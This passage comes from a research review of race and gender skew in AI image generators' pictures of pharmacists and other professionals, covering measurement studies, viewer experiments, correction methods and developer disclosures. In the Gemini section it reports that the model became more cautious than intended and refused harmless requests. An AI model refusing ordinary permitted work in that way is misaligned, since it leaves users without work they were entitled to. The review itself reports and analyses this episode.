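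The study treats the three raters' labels for each picture as separate observations, which makes its results look more certain than they are. The link between race and gender is still too strong to be chance when each picture is counted once. But it may come from the mix of specialties. The raters scored both models' obstetric anaesthetists as strongly feminine, and white people made up 44% of that group in DALL-E 2's pictures and 92% in Midjourney's. This difference alone could make women less likely than men to be white in DALL-E 2's pictures and more likely in Midjourney's, even if race and gender were unrelated within every specialty.

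## Stereotyped portrayal and its effect on viewers

An image model could generate the right number of Black women pharmacists and still give them nearly identical faces, or clothes that pharmacists don't wear to work. Counting the people in each group would not detect this, so some researchers have measured how alike the people in a group look, and how their expressions and clothing differ from those of other groups. A few have also run experiments to test whether such images change what viewers believe.

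### Faces that resemble one another

A neural network can turn a picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises it. Similar pictures get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity treats each list of numbers as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point the same way. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. A group's homogeneity is the average similarity over all pairs of pictures in the group.

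Mucher and colleagues measured how closely people in the same group resembled one another in the ID-style portraits from their audit of jobs, places and surnames. They used one kind of embedding for the whole picture and another for the face alone. They then subtracted the average similarity between people in different groups, to allow for features that all the portraits shared. They call the difference the homogeneity gap. If it is positive, members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders.

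In all three models, people labelled Black resembled one another more than members of any other racial group did. The effect was strongest in Flux Schnell, where the gap for Black faces was 0.110, even though that model produced the most varied faces overall. White faces also resembled one another in Stable Diffusion's portraits, where the gap was 0.107, compared with 0.065 for Asian faces.

Skin tone showed a larger difference. In Imagen 4 Fast's portraits, faces with the darkest skin, at a lightness (L*) below 40, had an average similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 in the next band, from 40 to 55. But the first figure comes from only 40 portraits, and the two bands probably differ in racial mix. Most people in the darkest band were labelled Black, while the next band likely includes several racial groups, whose faces would differ more anyway. The difference was smaller for Flux Schnell,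 with a similarity of 0.342 for the darkest skin and 0.251 for the lightest.

The software that produces the embeddings could also account for some of the gap. If it was trained mainly on light-skinned faces, it may be worse at telling dark-skinned faces apart, and so give similar embeddings even to photographs of different real Black people. Researchers could check this by running photographs of real people through the same software.

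For *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki used Stable Diffusion XL to generate 1,000 pictures for each of six groups, naming the race in the prompt. The pictures of White people varied most. Those of Middle Eastern people were the most alike, with an average similarity of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for Latino people. In a small sample the researchers inspected by eye, every Middle Eastern man had a beard and the women all seemed to wear traditional dress. These similarity scores can't be compared directly with those of Mucher and colleagues, because the two teams used different embeddings.

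### Expressions and clothing

*Evaluating diversity and stereotypes amongst AI generated representations of healthcare providers* (Agrawal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model portrays health workers when the prompt specifies their race, sex or both. The researchers combined the words "doctor", "physician", "internist", "surgeon" and "nurse" with one of five races, a sex or both, as in "female Black doctor". Including the five words on their own, this gave 90 prompts, and the model generated four pictures for each, or 360 in total. Google Vision, a program that names what it detects in a picture, gave each picture ten labels, which the researchers sorted into 12 categories.

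The study names the model as DALL-E 3. But the pictures date from December 2022 to July 2023, before OpenAI released that version, so they probably came from DALL-E 2.

| Group | How its labels differed |
|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | Fewer for formal clothing, such as "dress shirt", and more for facial features, such as "eyelash" |
| Black people, compared with white people | More for facial expressions, such as "smile" |
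| Pacific Islanders | More for facial expressions than white people, and the fewest of any race for formal clothing |
| American Indians | The most of any race for fashion, because of feathers and jewellery |

Agrawal and colleagues also grouped the pictures of Black and white health workers into five clusters by the similarity of their labels. The largest cluster, which had many labels for general clothing, contained 32 of the 60 pictures of Black health workers (53%) and 16 of the 60 pictures of white health workers (27%). The study gives half those percentages, apparently because it divided by all 120 pictures. Either way, the pictures of Black health workers were less varied, at least in the features that Google Vision labels.

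Some of these differences may come from the labelling program. Agrawal and colleagues cite earlier research on photographs of members of the US Congress, in which Google Vision more often attached "smile" to women and "suit" to men. The feathers are harder to explain that way. The harm done by a smile is unclear. The researchers suggest that it could make Black doctors look less serious, but a pharmacy might want all its staff to look friendly. They didn't ask viewers what they thought of the images.

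Van Kolfschooten and Pilottin (2024), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images*, looked at what health workers were doing in AI-generated pictures. They gave neutral prompts to Midjourney and ChatGPT (using DALL-E 3) and compared four pictures per prompt from each. The nurses were all women, and they held patients' hands instead of treating them. When the prompt specified a critical care nurse, the nurse was a man doing more complex medical work. Every dentist was a man with a woman as his assistant. Midjourney drew Black women only in stereotypically African-looking clothes.

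In one case, Midjourney was asked to draw a patient requesting a prescription from a general practitioner and drew a pharmacist instead. The study had four pictures per prompt, which is enough to illustrate stereotypes but too few to show how common they are.

Gandhi and colleagues found that AI-generated ophthalmologists were younger than those in search-engine pictures and more often wore stereotypical medical clothing.

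### Sexualised pictures of women of colour

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, reported that Stable Diffusion sexualised women of colour. They tested version 2.1 with prompts that asked for front-facing photos of people of different genders and 27 nationalities but did not name a profession. They blurred the sexualised pictures in the paper to avoid putting more such images online.

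Generating more images of women of colour could make this kind of stereotype worse. But the finding comes from a model that Stability AI has since replaced several times.

A later study, *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the problem may be rare in plain portraits of workers. The researchers used Stable Diffusion XL to make about 2,400 pictures of people in 12 occupations. One of them checked every picture for sexual content and removed a single questionable one. But the prompts asked only for "a photo of the face", which leaves little room for revealing clothes or poses, and the researchers didn't report results by race, so the check can't show whether newer models still treat women of colour differently in full-length pictures.

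### The claim that these pictures deter people

Many studies of AI-generated images of professionals warn that the images could do harm. Hartley and Fisher fear that the images send future doctors subtle messages about which careers suit them. Choi and colleagues say they could affect trainees' interest in critical care and patients' trust in the health system. Mucher and colleagues imagine a schoolgirl who asks for a picture of a lawyer six times, gets a white man each time and learns that lawyers don't look like her.

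The argument applies to pharmacy only if every step in it holds. Image models must draw a skewed set of pharmacists, and people must see enough of these pictures for them to matter. The pictures must change what people believe about who becomes a pharmacist. Those beliefs must then put women and people from minorities off the profession, or lead patients and colleagues to treat them worse.

The evidence for the skew is good, at least for some models. AlDahoul and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures of pharmacists with Stable Diffusion XL, far more than the Australian study used. Their program classed 28.5% as women and 66.6% as white. It classed only 5.6% as Indian or as East or Southeast Asian, whereas Asian people make up roughly a quarter or more of British pharmacists. Women made up 4.9% of the same model's doctors and 99.3% of its nurses, so its pharmacists were less often male than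 its doctors but still far more often male than real pharmacists are.

Other systems, including DALL-E 3 when Hammad and Sowah used it through OpenAI's programming interface, have generated mostly images of women for a wide range of jobs. The argument therefore applies only to particular models and ways of using them.

### How much of this people see

OpenAI's total of more than 3 billion images a week isn't broken down by how many show pharmacists or how many reach anyone besides the user. Gandhi and colleagues report that generated pictures of clinicians already appear in medical education and in material for the public.

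Users also influence which pictures the public sees by choosing which ones to keep. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* covers five experiments with 2,994 American adults. Participants made fewer biased choices when fewer of the available pictures were stereotypical. Making people aware of the problem did not stop them from choosing stereotypes that seemed harmless.

Generated pictures are only part of what people see of pharmacists. In *Analyzing pharmacist representation in public-facing health media*, Gessl, Brodtka and colleagues (2023) examined 12 issues of *Apotheken Umschau*, a free health magazine given out by German pharmacies. The magazine has a reported readership of almost 17 million a month, or 23% of Germans aged 14 and over. Of the 241 people in its pictures of health care, 50 were pharmacists, of whom 64% were women, compared with 72% of pharmacists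 in Germany. With only 50 pharmacists, the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 76%, which includes 72%, so the difference may be due to chance. Gessl and colleagues didn't record race.

Pharmacists were less prominent in the articles than in the pictures. Although pharmacies pay for the magazine, only 14% of the direct quotations came from pharmacists, compared with 42% from doctors. Women made up 56% of the pharmacists quoted. Gessl and colleagues also cite a study of American film and television from 1970 to 2013, which found mostly negative portrayals of pharmacists.

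Replacing the magazine's photographs with portraits like those in the Australian study would therefore reduce the share of women from nearly two-thirds to none. But most of its readers are over 60 and unlikely to be choosing a career. People also meet real pharmacists when they collect prescriptions, so they may find it easier to discount a misleading picture of a pharmacist than one of an interventional cardiologist.

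### Experiments on viewers

The clearest evidence that pictures can strengthen gender associations comes from ordinary web images. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to look up 22 occupations each, using either pictures on Google or written descriptions in Google News. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. The 423 people who completed the task rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 for women to 1 for men.

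People who had searched for pictures gave ratings that were, on average, 0.06 further from neutral than those of either other group. If the scale is read as a share of men, that is a difference of about three percentage points, such as 63% instead of 60%. The pictures participants chose were 0.42 more gendered than the written descriptions, so the difference in beliefs was only about a seventh of the difference in the material.

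Guilbeault and colleagues also used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Someone who is faster when "men" shares a key with "science" gets a positive score. People who had searched for pictures scored 0.11 higher than the control group, and the two groups still differed three days later. The difference between the picture group and the group that read descriptions was smaller and not statistically significant. The researchers consider these results suggestive, partly because psychologists disagree about how reliable the test is.

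Sim and colleagues ran a similar test with generated pictures and got a different result. In three studies with 1,881 people in total, most participants used what they thought was a new image generator. It showed four pictures for each of 12 occupations, such as physicist and nurse, and the researchers controlled how many of the four were women. A comparison group saw only objects, such as books and a DVD. The implicit test measured how much more strongly people linked brilliance with men than with women.

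| Pictures shown for each occupation | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only objects | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| None, test only | | 0.18 | |
| All four of the stereotypical gender | 0.18 | | |
| Three of the stereotypical gender, one of the other | 0.15 | | |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | | 0.17 |
| All four of the less expected gender | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotypical pictures did not increase the bias. For the fully stereotypical set, the upper end of the 95% interval was an increase of about 0.16 standard deviations. If scores varied about as much in both experiments, the 0.11 increase that Guilbeault and colleagues found would be about a third of a standard deviation. But the two experiments tested different associations, and participants in the earlier one searched for and selected pictures themselves. Sim and colleagues suggest that people already held the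 stereotype so firmly that 48 more pictures made little difference.

Mucher and colleagues cite this research as showing that exposure to biased AI output increases implicit bias, but it found no such increase.

In Study 1, pictures that defied the stereotype, such as four female physicists, lowered the bias by 0.29 standard deviations compared with seeing only objects. The reduction was 0.13 in Study 2, which was not statistically significant, and in Study 3 the bias was slightly higher than with objects. Averaging the three studies, weighted by size, gives a reduction of about 0.11, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.23, so the true effect could be zero. Participants in Studies 1 and 2 also answered direct questions about gender and brilliance. In Study 1, the pictures had no significant effect on those answers.

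Frequent users of image generators expressed more sexist views. Sim and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure could explain this, but so could differences in who uses the tools most. Men, for example, scored higher on most of the same measures of sexism.

AlDahoul and colleagues found clearer effects by asking a more direct question. Participants in each of four experiments looked at six generated pictures, described the person in each one, and then estimated a percentage:

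- **Race at work:** the share of American chefs, dietitians or journalists who are white
- **Gender at work:** the share of accountants, mathematical scientists or tailors who are men
- **Beards:** the share of Middle Eastern men who have one
- **Head coverings:** the share of Middle Eastern women who wear one

For each question, a separate group of 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures. One-sided sets of pictures, such as six male accountants, raised the estimates in every experiment except the one on race at work. More varied sets lowered them in all four experiments. The results did not differ significantly between pictures the researchers said came from AI and those they said came from an artist.

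These results support the idea that pictures affect beliefs about who does a job, but they may overstate the effect outside the laboratory. Participants gave their estimates immediately after describing the six people, so they may have used the pictures as a clue or guessed what the researchers wanted. A higher estimate also isn't necessarily less accurate. Someone who thinks that 40% of a mostly male profession are men could end up closer to the truth after seeing six men. One-sided pictures had no significant effect in the experiment most relevant to the whiteness of generated pharmacists.

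Neither of the experiments with generated pictures showed viewers a pharmacist, and their existing beliefs about the profession could change the result. A male pharmacist confirms or defies the stereotype depending on whether most people think of pharmacists as men or as women.

### From beliefs to careers and treatment

The evidence is weakest for an effect on career choice. Nobody in these experiments chose a degree or a job, and none of the results shows that generated pictures have deterred anyone from becoming a pharmacist.

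The closest evidence comes from research on hiring by Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), described by Sim and colleagues. People who had seen stereotypical search results for an occupation favoured men more in hiring decisions than people who had seen less stereotypical ones. Van Kolfschooten and Pilottin cite a study in which gender-biased pictures from anatomy textbooks affected medical students' implicit attitudes but not the views they expressed. Together, these studies make it plausible that stereotyped images affect how women in pharmacy are treated, but they do not show how large the effect would be or how long it would last.

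Van Kolfschooten and Pilottin also argue that stereotypes could harm patients. They cite evidence that people with more negative stereotypes of health professionals avoid care more often and are less likely to follow advice. That evidence doesn't easily apply to stereotypes about race and gender, because a person can believe that most pharmacists are white men without thinking badly of pharmacists.

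Pharmacy's history is a reason for caution about claims that stereotyped images deter people from a profession. Women's share of British pharmacists rose from 19% in 1964 to 62% in 2017. The pictures of pharmacists that people saw in those decades did not prevent this rise, although they could have slowed it. Howells and colleagues interviewed only people who had become pharmacists, so their interviews can't show what put other women off.

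Any effect of generated pictures on how customers treat pharmacy staff would be hard to separate from the effect of everyday experience. Gessl and colleagues report that German community pharmacies employ about 53,000 pharmacists, 74% of them women, and 106,000 other pharmacy staff, 96% of them women. By these figures, about 76% of the men in these jobs are pharmacists, compared with about 28% of the women. A customer who assumes that the man behind the counter is the pharmacist may have learned to do so from visiting pharmacies rather than from generated pictures.

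## Where the skew arises and what correction does

The pharmacist an image model draws by default depends on several stages, from the photographs its developers collected to the final wording of the prompt. Any stage can skew the result, and developers or outside researchers have proposed corrections for each.

| Stage | How it can skew the pictures | Possible remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
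| Training pictures | Some groups appear rarely, or only in certain jobs | Collect different pictures | Expensive, and only the developer can do it |
| Captions | They name race mainly when someone isn't white | Name race equally often for everyone | Someone has to judge the race of real people |
| Guidance | It exaggerates what is typical of the prompt | Weaken it, or steer each picture towards a chosen group | Pictures may match the prompt less well |
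| Fine-tuning | It can favour a narrow range of faces | Add more varied examples | Variety can spread to prompts that call for none |
| Prompt rewriting | It can add stereotyped details | Add chosen traits in chosen proportions | Users often can't see or stop it |

### Training pictures and captions

OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 on pictures and captions from public and licensed sources, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). Other developers used collections scraped from the web. Porikli and Porikli (2025) warn in *Hidden Bias in the Machine* that gaps and labelling errors in such collections carry over into the models. If most photographs captioned "pharmacist" show men, a model will learn to associate pharmacists with men, regardless of the proportion of men on the professional register.

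A group can also be common in the training pictures and still rarely appear in generated images of a profession. When Porikli and Porikli asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for people in well-paid roles, such as doctor and engineer, 3% looked Latino, compared with 32% for low-paid roles, such as janitor and farmer. The model could evidently draw Latino people, so adding more photographs of them in general might not help. It would probably need more photographs of Latino doctors.

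Captions can make the skew worse. People rarely write "a white pharmacist" in a caption, but they may well write "an Asian pharmacist". Suppose 80 of 100 photographs of pharmacists show white people, and the captions name race for one of those 80 and for 15 of the other 20. That leaves 84 photographs captioned "a pharmacist", of which 79, or 94%, show white people. A model that learned perfectly from these captions would draw white people 94% of the time for "a pharmacist", although they make up 80% of the photographs. Captions such as "female doctor" and "male nurse" could have the same effect on gender.

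Developers could remove this effect by naming race equally often in the captions for every group. If half the captions in each group named race, 80% of the unlabelled pharmacists would be white again, and the model could still learn what "an Asian pharmacist" means. But someone would have to label the race of millions of real people from their photographs, and people disagree about such labels.

Generated images may also end up in later training data. Porikli and Porikli warn that this could make the next models more biased. A developer who corrected the current training photographs would then have to keep checking new images.

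### Guidance

Most diffusion models use a technique called classifier-free guidance to make pictures match the prompt more closely. At each step, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The program then exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε_without + w · (ε_with − ε_without)

If w is 1, the result is the estimate made with the prompt. Higher values push the picture further towards whatever distinguishes that prompt from others.

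In an idealised version, guidance raises the strength of the association between a picture and the prompt to the power w. Suppose men and women are equally common in the training pictures as a whole, but 60% of the pharmacists are men. The association is then 60 to 40. With w = 3, men's share becomes

0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.216 / 0.280 ≈ 0.77

A 60 to 40 association has become 77 to 23. With w = 7.5, the setting in *Who Defines Fairness?*, it would become about 95 to 5. Real models don't follow the formula exactly, and that study kept w fixed for its main tests, so it can't show how much guidance adds to the skew in practice.

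Guidance exaggerates how pharmacists differ from people in general, so it can reduce a majority's share. If men made up 60% of the pharmacists but 70% of everyone in the training pictures, the same formula with w = 3 would reduce men's share of the generated pharmacists to 38%. Guidance could therefore help explain an all-male set only if the model had linked men more strongly to pharmacists than to people in general.

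The simplest remedy is to lower w, which tends to make the pictures more varied but less close to the prompt. A method called Fair Diffusion instead adds a second push during generation, towards or away from a trait such as "female". It requires access to the model's internal calculations, so people who use an image generator through a chat assistant can't apply it themselves.

### Fine-tuning

After the main training, developers usually fine-tune a model on a smaller set of examples or on people's ratings of its pictures. If raters prefer polished portraits of young, conventionally attractive people, the model may learn to draw a narrower range of faces.

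Developers can use the same stage to widen the range of people the model depicts. OpenAI said in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that it planned to include more diverse examples in this later training. Changing the model this way doesn't require editing every prompt, but outsiders can't easily see what changed.

A lighter method, ITI-GEN, does not change the main model. It learns a few extra pieces of prompt, stored as numbers, from reference photographs of each group. Shukla and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that it often produced visible flaws. About 7% of its pictures contained no person, compared with 1% for their own method. But they tested ITI-GEN on more traits at once than the three it was designed to handle.

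### Prompt rewriting

Prompt rewriting is the easiest stage for developers to change because it requires no new training, but it can also introduce stereotypes. Baumann (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, examined the revised prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. The test used 8,960 prompts in 15 languages, covering 31 combinations of language and cultural setting.

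Compared with English prompts that named no setting, prompts set in the United States gained the fewest cultural details. Prompts for non-Western and non-English-speaking settings gained far more, and these details came from a small set of stereotyped words that recurred across unrelated topics.

Baumann tested whether rewriting caused the stereotypes in the pictures by running the original and revised prompts through image models that had no rewriting step. The revised prompts produced more stereotyped pictures. This is much stronger evidence than an audit of finished pictures, because only the wording changed. But the test concerned cultural stereotypes and didn't measure how often rewriting makes a pharmacist a man. Rewriting might also explain why ChatGPT drew "UK" doctors as white and "NHS" doctors as members of ethnic minorities, but checking this would require the revised prompts.

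Users can try to correct the skew themselves by asking for diversity. Raza and colleagues compared neutral prompts with prompts that explicitly asked for diversity, for chief executives, nurses, software engineers, teachers and athletes. The table averages their results across the five jobs. The percentages for white people are calculated only among people the raters classed as Asian, Black or white.

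| Model | Women, neutral prompt | Women, diversity prompt | White, neutral prompt | White, diversity prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 64% | 72% | 4% | 16% |
| Imagen 4 | 58% | 84% | 66% | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57% | 60% | 76% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 40% | 78% | 66% | 0% |
| Grok-2 | 40% | 82% | 68% | 8% |

FLUX.1-dev's images of software engineers came closest to matching the instructions. The neutral prompt produced only men, 70% of them white. With the diversity prompt, 43% were women, and Asian, Black and white people appeared equally often.

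Other sets stayed uniform but switched from one group to another. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's nurses went from all white to all Black, and its teachers from all white to all Asian. Grok-2's software engineers went from all men to all women, none of them white. Some sets hardly changed. The racial mix of DALL-E 3's athletes stayed the same, and women's share of its nurses went from 30% to 29%.

DALL-E 3's images of chief executives became more varied by race but less varied by gender. The share of white people rose from 10% to 40% and the share of Asian people fell from 80% to 40%, while the share of women rose from 70% to 100%. Each set had only ten pictures, so many of the smaller changes could be due to chance, but a switch from all men to all women could not.

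The new uniformity probably arises because the model generates each portrait independently. If the word "diverse" makes an Asian woman the most likely result for a chief executive, every run can produce one. A varied set requires different instructions for different pictures.

### Correcting one trait can worsen another

Shukla and colleagues developed a method called BiasConnect to predict these side effects. They applied it to 26 occupations, including pharmacist, and eight traits: gender, age, ethnicity, body type, disability, clothing, emotion and surroundings. The method works as follows:

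1. Generate 48 pictures from a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a pharmacist".
2. Change one trait in the prompt and generate 48 pictures of each version. For gender, the versions are "a male pharmacist" and "a female pharmacist".
3. Have a program that answers questions about pictures record all eight traits in every picture.
4. For each trait, measure how far the neutral pictures are from a target mix, on a scale from 0 (on target) to 1 (completely skewed).
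5. Pool the changed versions in equal numbers. This simulates a model that someone has corrected for that one trait. Measure the other traits again.
6. Subtract the new distance from the old one.

For a corrected trait x and another trait y, the result is

IS(x, y) = distance of y before − distance of y after

A positive score means correcting trait x also improved trait y, and a negative score means it made y worse. The scores fill a matrix with a row for each corrected trait and a column for each affected one. The matrix needn't be symmetrical, because varying ethnicity may change the gender balance even if varying gender doesn't change the ethnic balance.

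In Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures of librarians, informal clothes made people look happier, and varying the clothing improved the mix of emotions by 0.31. The test in which South Asian athletes were mostly male scored −0.40 for gender. If the target is equal numbers of men and women, a rise in men's share from 60% to 80% would produce that score.

The researchers also used ITI-GEN to correct one trait at a time, and in 29.4% of cases this made another trait worse. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.65, so the matrix is a useful guide but often wrong about particular cases. Errors by the labelling program also affect the scores, which moved by 17.3% when the researchers deliberately changed 10% of the program's answers.

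The choice of target also matters. Shukla and colleagues aimed for equal shares of each category within a trait. Their disability categories were fit, blind, wearing a hearing aid and using a wheelchair, so three-quarters of an ideal set of pharmacists would have a disability, which few people would want as a default. For computer programmers, the researchers tried a more realistic target based on 48 pictures from Google. With the Kandinsky 2.2 model, the score for varying clothing went from +0.88 to −0.79, because the programmers in those pictures mostly wore informal clothes.

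Their correction method, InterMit, lets users choose the target mix and how much each trait matters. It uses the matrix to find the trait whose correction should help most overall, rewrites the prompt to include every version of that trait, and measures again. It stops when the weighted average distance falls below 0.35. If a user corrects both gender and ethnicity, the new prompts cover every combination of the two, which can fill groups that separate corrections might miss.

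On Stable Diffusion 1.4, InterMit reduced the average distance to 0.33, compared with 0.52 for ITI-GEN. It also needed fewer corrections, 2.38 on average instead of 3.15. Pharmacists were harder to correct than average, with a distance of 0.40 even after InterMit corrected age, body type, disability and ethnicity.

An average across traits can be low even when one trait remains badly skewed. For lawyers, the user gave gender and emotion equal weight, but InterMit corrected only emotion and stopped when the average distance reached 0.33. The distance could have been 0 for emotion and 0.66 for gender, in which case 83% of the lawyers would still have been the same gender. Someone who cared mainly about the share of lawyers who were women would need to give gender more weight or set a separate limit for it.

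### Making the user state the mix

*Who Defines Fairness?* describes a system that requires an explicit target before it makes pictures. A user can ask for equal shares, real proportions in a country or worldwide, or some other mix. For real proportions, a language model looks for statistics and returns them with sources and a confidence score. In one example, it gave the racial mix of doctors as 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82.

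The system then divides the pictures among prompts that each name a group, roughly in proportion to the groups' target shares. For 50 pictures of doctors, about 10 would come from "a doctor who is Asian". This avoids the problem with a general request for diversity, because different pictures get different instructions. If there are no reliable statistics, as for "a smiling person", the system aims for equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick skin types unless the user specifies otherwise.

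In a test of 30 occupations with Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion, skin tone varied with the status of the job without correction. Fewer than 2% of the people shown in high-status jobs had one of the two darkest skin types, compared with over 48% in low-status jobs. When the correction aimed for equal shares of the demographic groups, the high-status figure rose to 30%.

To compare methods, the researchers grouped skin tones into light, medium and dark, and added up the squared differences between each group's share and one third. A score of 0 means equal shares, and a set with only one group scores 0.67.

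| Method | High-status jobs | Moderate-status jobs | Low-status jobs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 | 0.129 |
| EntiGen (fixed additions to the prompt) | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 | 0.378 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 | 0.335 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 | 0.086 |
| Target-based prompting | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.030 |

EntiGen and ITI-GEN made the mix less even than no correction. With EntiGen, 93% of people in low-status jobs had dark skin. The researchers attribute this to captions, which often mention dark skin but rarely mention light skin. A model may therefore respond strongly to "dark skin" and hardly at all to "light skin", even when the instructions for both are equal. This is plausible, but they didn't examine any captions to test it.

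Fair Diffusion worked best for moderate-status jobs but increased the skew for low-status jobs, because it pushed towards darker skin where dark skin was already common. A correction that doesn't account for the model's existing skew in each job can therefore reduce the skew for some jobs and increase it for others.

For occupations, the target-based system used racial labels in its prompts, but the researchers measured only skin tone. The test therefore doesn't show whether the system would produce the ethnic mix of British pharmacists if a user asked for it. The researchers also didn't check whether naming a group changed people's clothes, expressions or surroundings. They note that someone could use the same controls to exclude people, for example by setting a target of only white pharmacists. Anyone who reads the settings could at least see such a target.

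### The suspension of Gemini's pictures of people

Google added image generation to its Gemini chat assistant in early February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) describes public anger over Gemini's images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and its apparent refusal to depict white people. Google then stopped Gemini from generating images of people, as Morris (2024) reported on 22 February in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

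Google published its explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Raghavan wrote that the company had wanted the feature to work for users around the world, and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity. But he said a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

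Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for prompts that clearly shouldn't produce a range. The model had also become much more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests. Only the first is a failure of diversity correction, because the second could have happened in a system that never tried to vary race or gender.

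He didn't say whether the tuning had changed the image model, the chat model or the rewritten prompts, and he gave no figures for how often the errors occurred. The episode shows that a correction can override obvious context in a widely used product, but not that any particular method will do so.

Nazi soldiers are fairly easy to depict accurately because there was almost no variety in their race or gender. British pharmacists in 1964 are harder because about a fifth of them were women. A correction based on today's register would produce far too many women, while a rule that turned off all variety for historical prompts would produce none.

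### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI published figures on representation when it replaced DALL-E 3 with GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025. It gave both models prompts for individuals, such as "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers, and ran each prompt 20 times to see how often the results varied.

| | DALL-E 3, individuals | GPT-4o, individuals | DALL-E 3, groups | GPT-4o, groups |
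|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 14% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Prompts that gave both genders | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |

As in the pharmacist study, women were far less common in DALL-E 3's pictures of individuals than in its pictures of groups. GPT-4o's pictures varied more on every measure in the table, but 54% of the prompts for individuals still produced the same gender in all 20 runs.

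OpenAI concludes that GPT-4o showed less bias than DALL-E 3 on all its measures. GPT-4o's images were more varied, but not every group's share rose. Black people rose from 0% to 19% of individuals, while East Asian people fell from 7% to 2%. The combined share of East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people fell from 7% to 4%. For British pharmacists, whose largest minority is Asian, that change would be in the wrong direction. OpenAI doesn't compare its results with any workforce or population, and says its figures don't imply a single correct mix.

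The company reports gender, race and skin tone in separate tables and doesn't break down the results by combinations of them. Based on those totals, women who weren't classed as white could have made up anywhere from 0% to 10% of the individuals DALL-E 3 depicted and from 0% to 21% of those GPT-4o depicted. From DALL-E 3 to GPT-4o, their share could therefore have risen by as much as 21 percentage points or fallen by as much as 10.

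OpenAI also tested for errors like Gemini's, using prompts such as "the founding fathers" that should produce people of a predictable race and gender. DALL-E 3's pictures matched expectations 92% of the time and GPT-4o's 97%. This is evidence that a developer can increase variety without making such errors more common. But the test covers only prompts for which everyone pictured should share the same race and gender, so it leaves out cases like the pharmacists of 1964.

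OpenAI's documents for its later models, the *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), report how well the company blocks forbidden pictures, such as sexual or violent ones. Neither reports the gender or race of people drawn from ordinary prompts, so a system could pass all those tests and still draw every pharmacist as a man.

Google has disclosed less, saying that it evaluated representation but not what it found. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* mentions evaluations by specialised teams, and the company's page for Nano Banana 2 also mentions evaluations of representation. The model card for Nano Banana 2, also called Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, gives detailed scores for picture quality and editing but none for gender, race or their combinations.

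### Whether developers should correct by default

The case for correction is that a model has to draw someone, and its uncorrected default reflects which photographs people published, how they captioned them and how strongly the developer set the guidance. The user chose none of these, and they can make the pictures differ greatly from the real profession, as happened with Australian pharmacists.

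Relying on users to notice and fix the problem is unlikely to work, because someone who wants a single picture can't tell a skewed default from chance, while the developer can detect the skew by running the prompt hundreds of times. Users who want a particular kind of person can still ask for one, provided the system follows explicit instructions.

The opposing argument is that a prompt is an instruction, and that changing it without telling the user replaces the user's preferences with the developer's. The developer also has to decide which mix is right, and people disagree about that. Hidden changes make mistakes harder to trace, and Baumann's results suggest that rewriting can add stereotypes that weren't in the request. Gemini's errors show how badly a general rule can fit a specific prompt. On this view, the system should draw what the prompt describes and let users add details.

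One weakness in that position is that leaving the prompt unchanged doesn't make the result neutral, because the developer has already influenced the default through training and guidance. Another is that users' own additions work unreliably. In a study by Raza and colleagues, a request for diversity produced only Black nurses. Naming a specific gender or race usually works better, but the user has to know that the default is skewed.

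The objections are stronger against hidden rewriting than against correction in general. A developer could vary gender and race only where the prompt and its context leave them open, choose each combination at random in stated proportions, and show the user the final prompt. The user could then remove an added word such as "female".

Someone would still have to choose the proportions, and the system would have to recognise when context rules out variety. But if the proportions and the final prompt were public, outsiders could check the developer's choices against the pictures.
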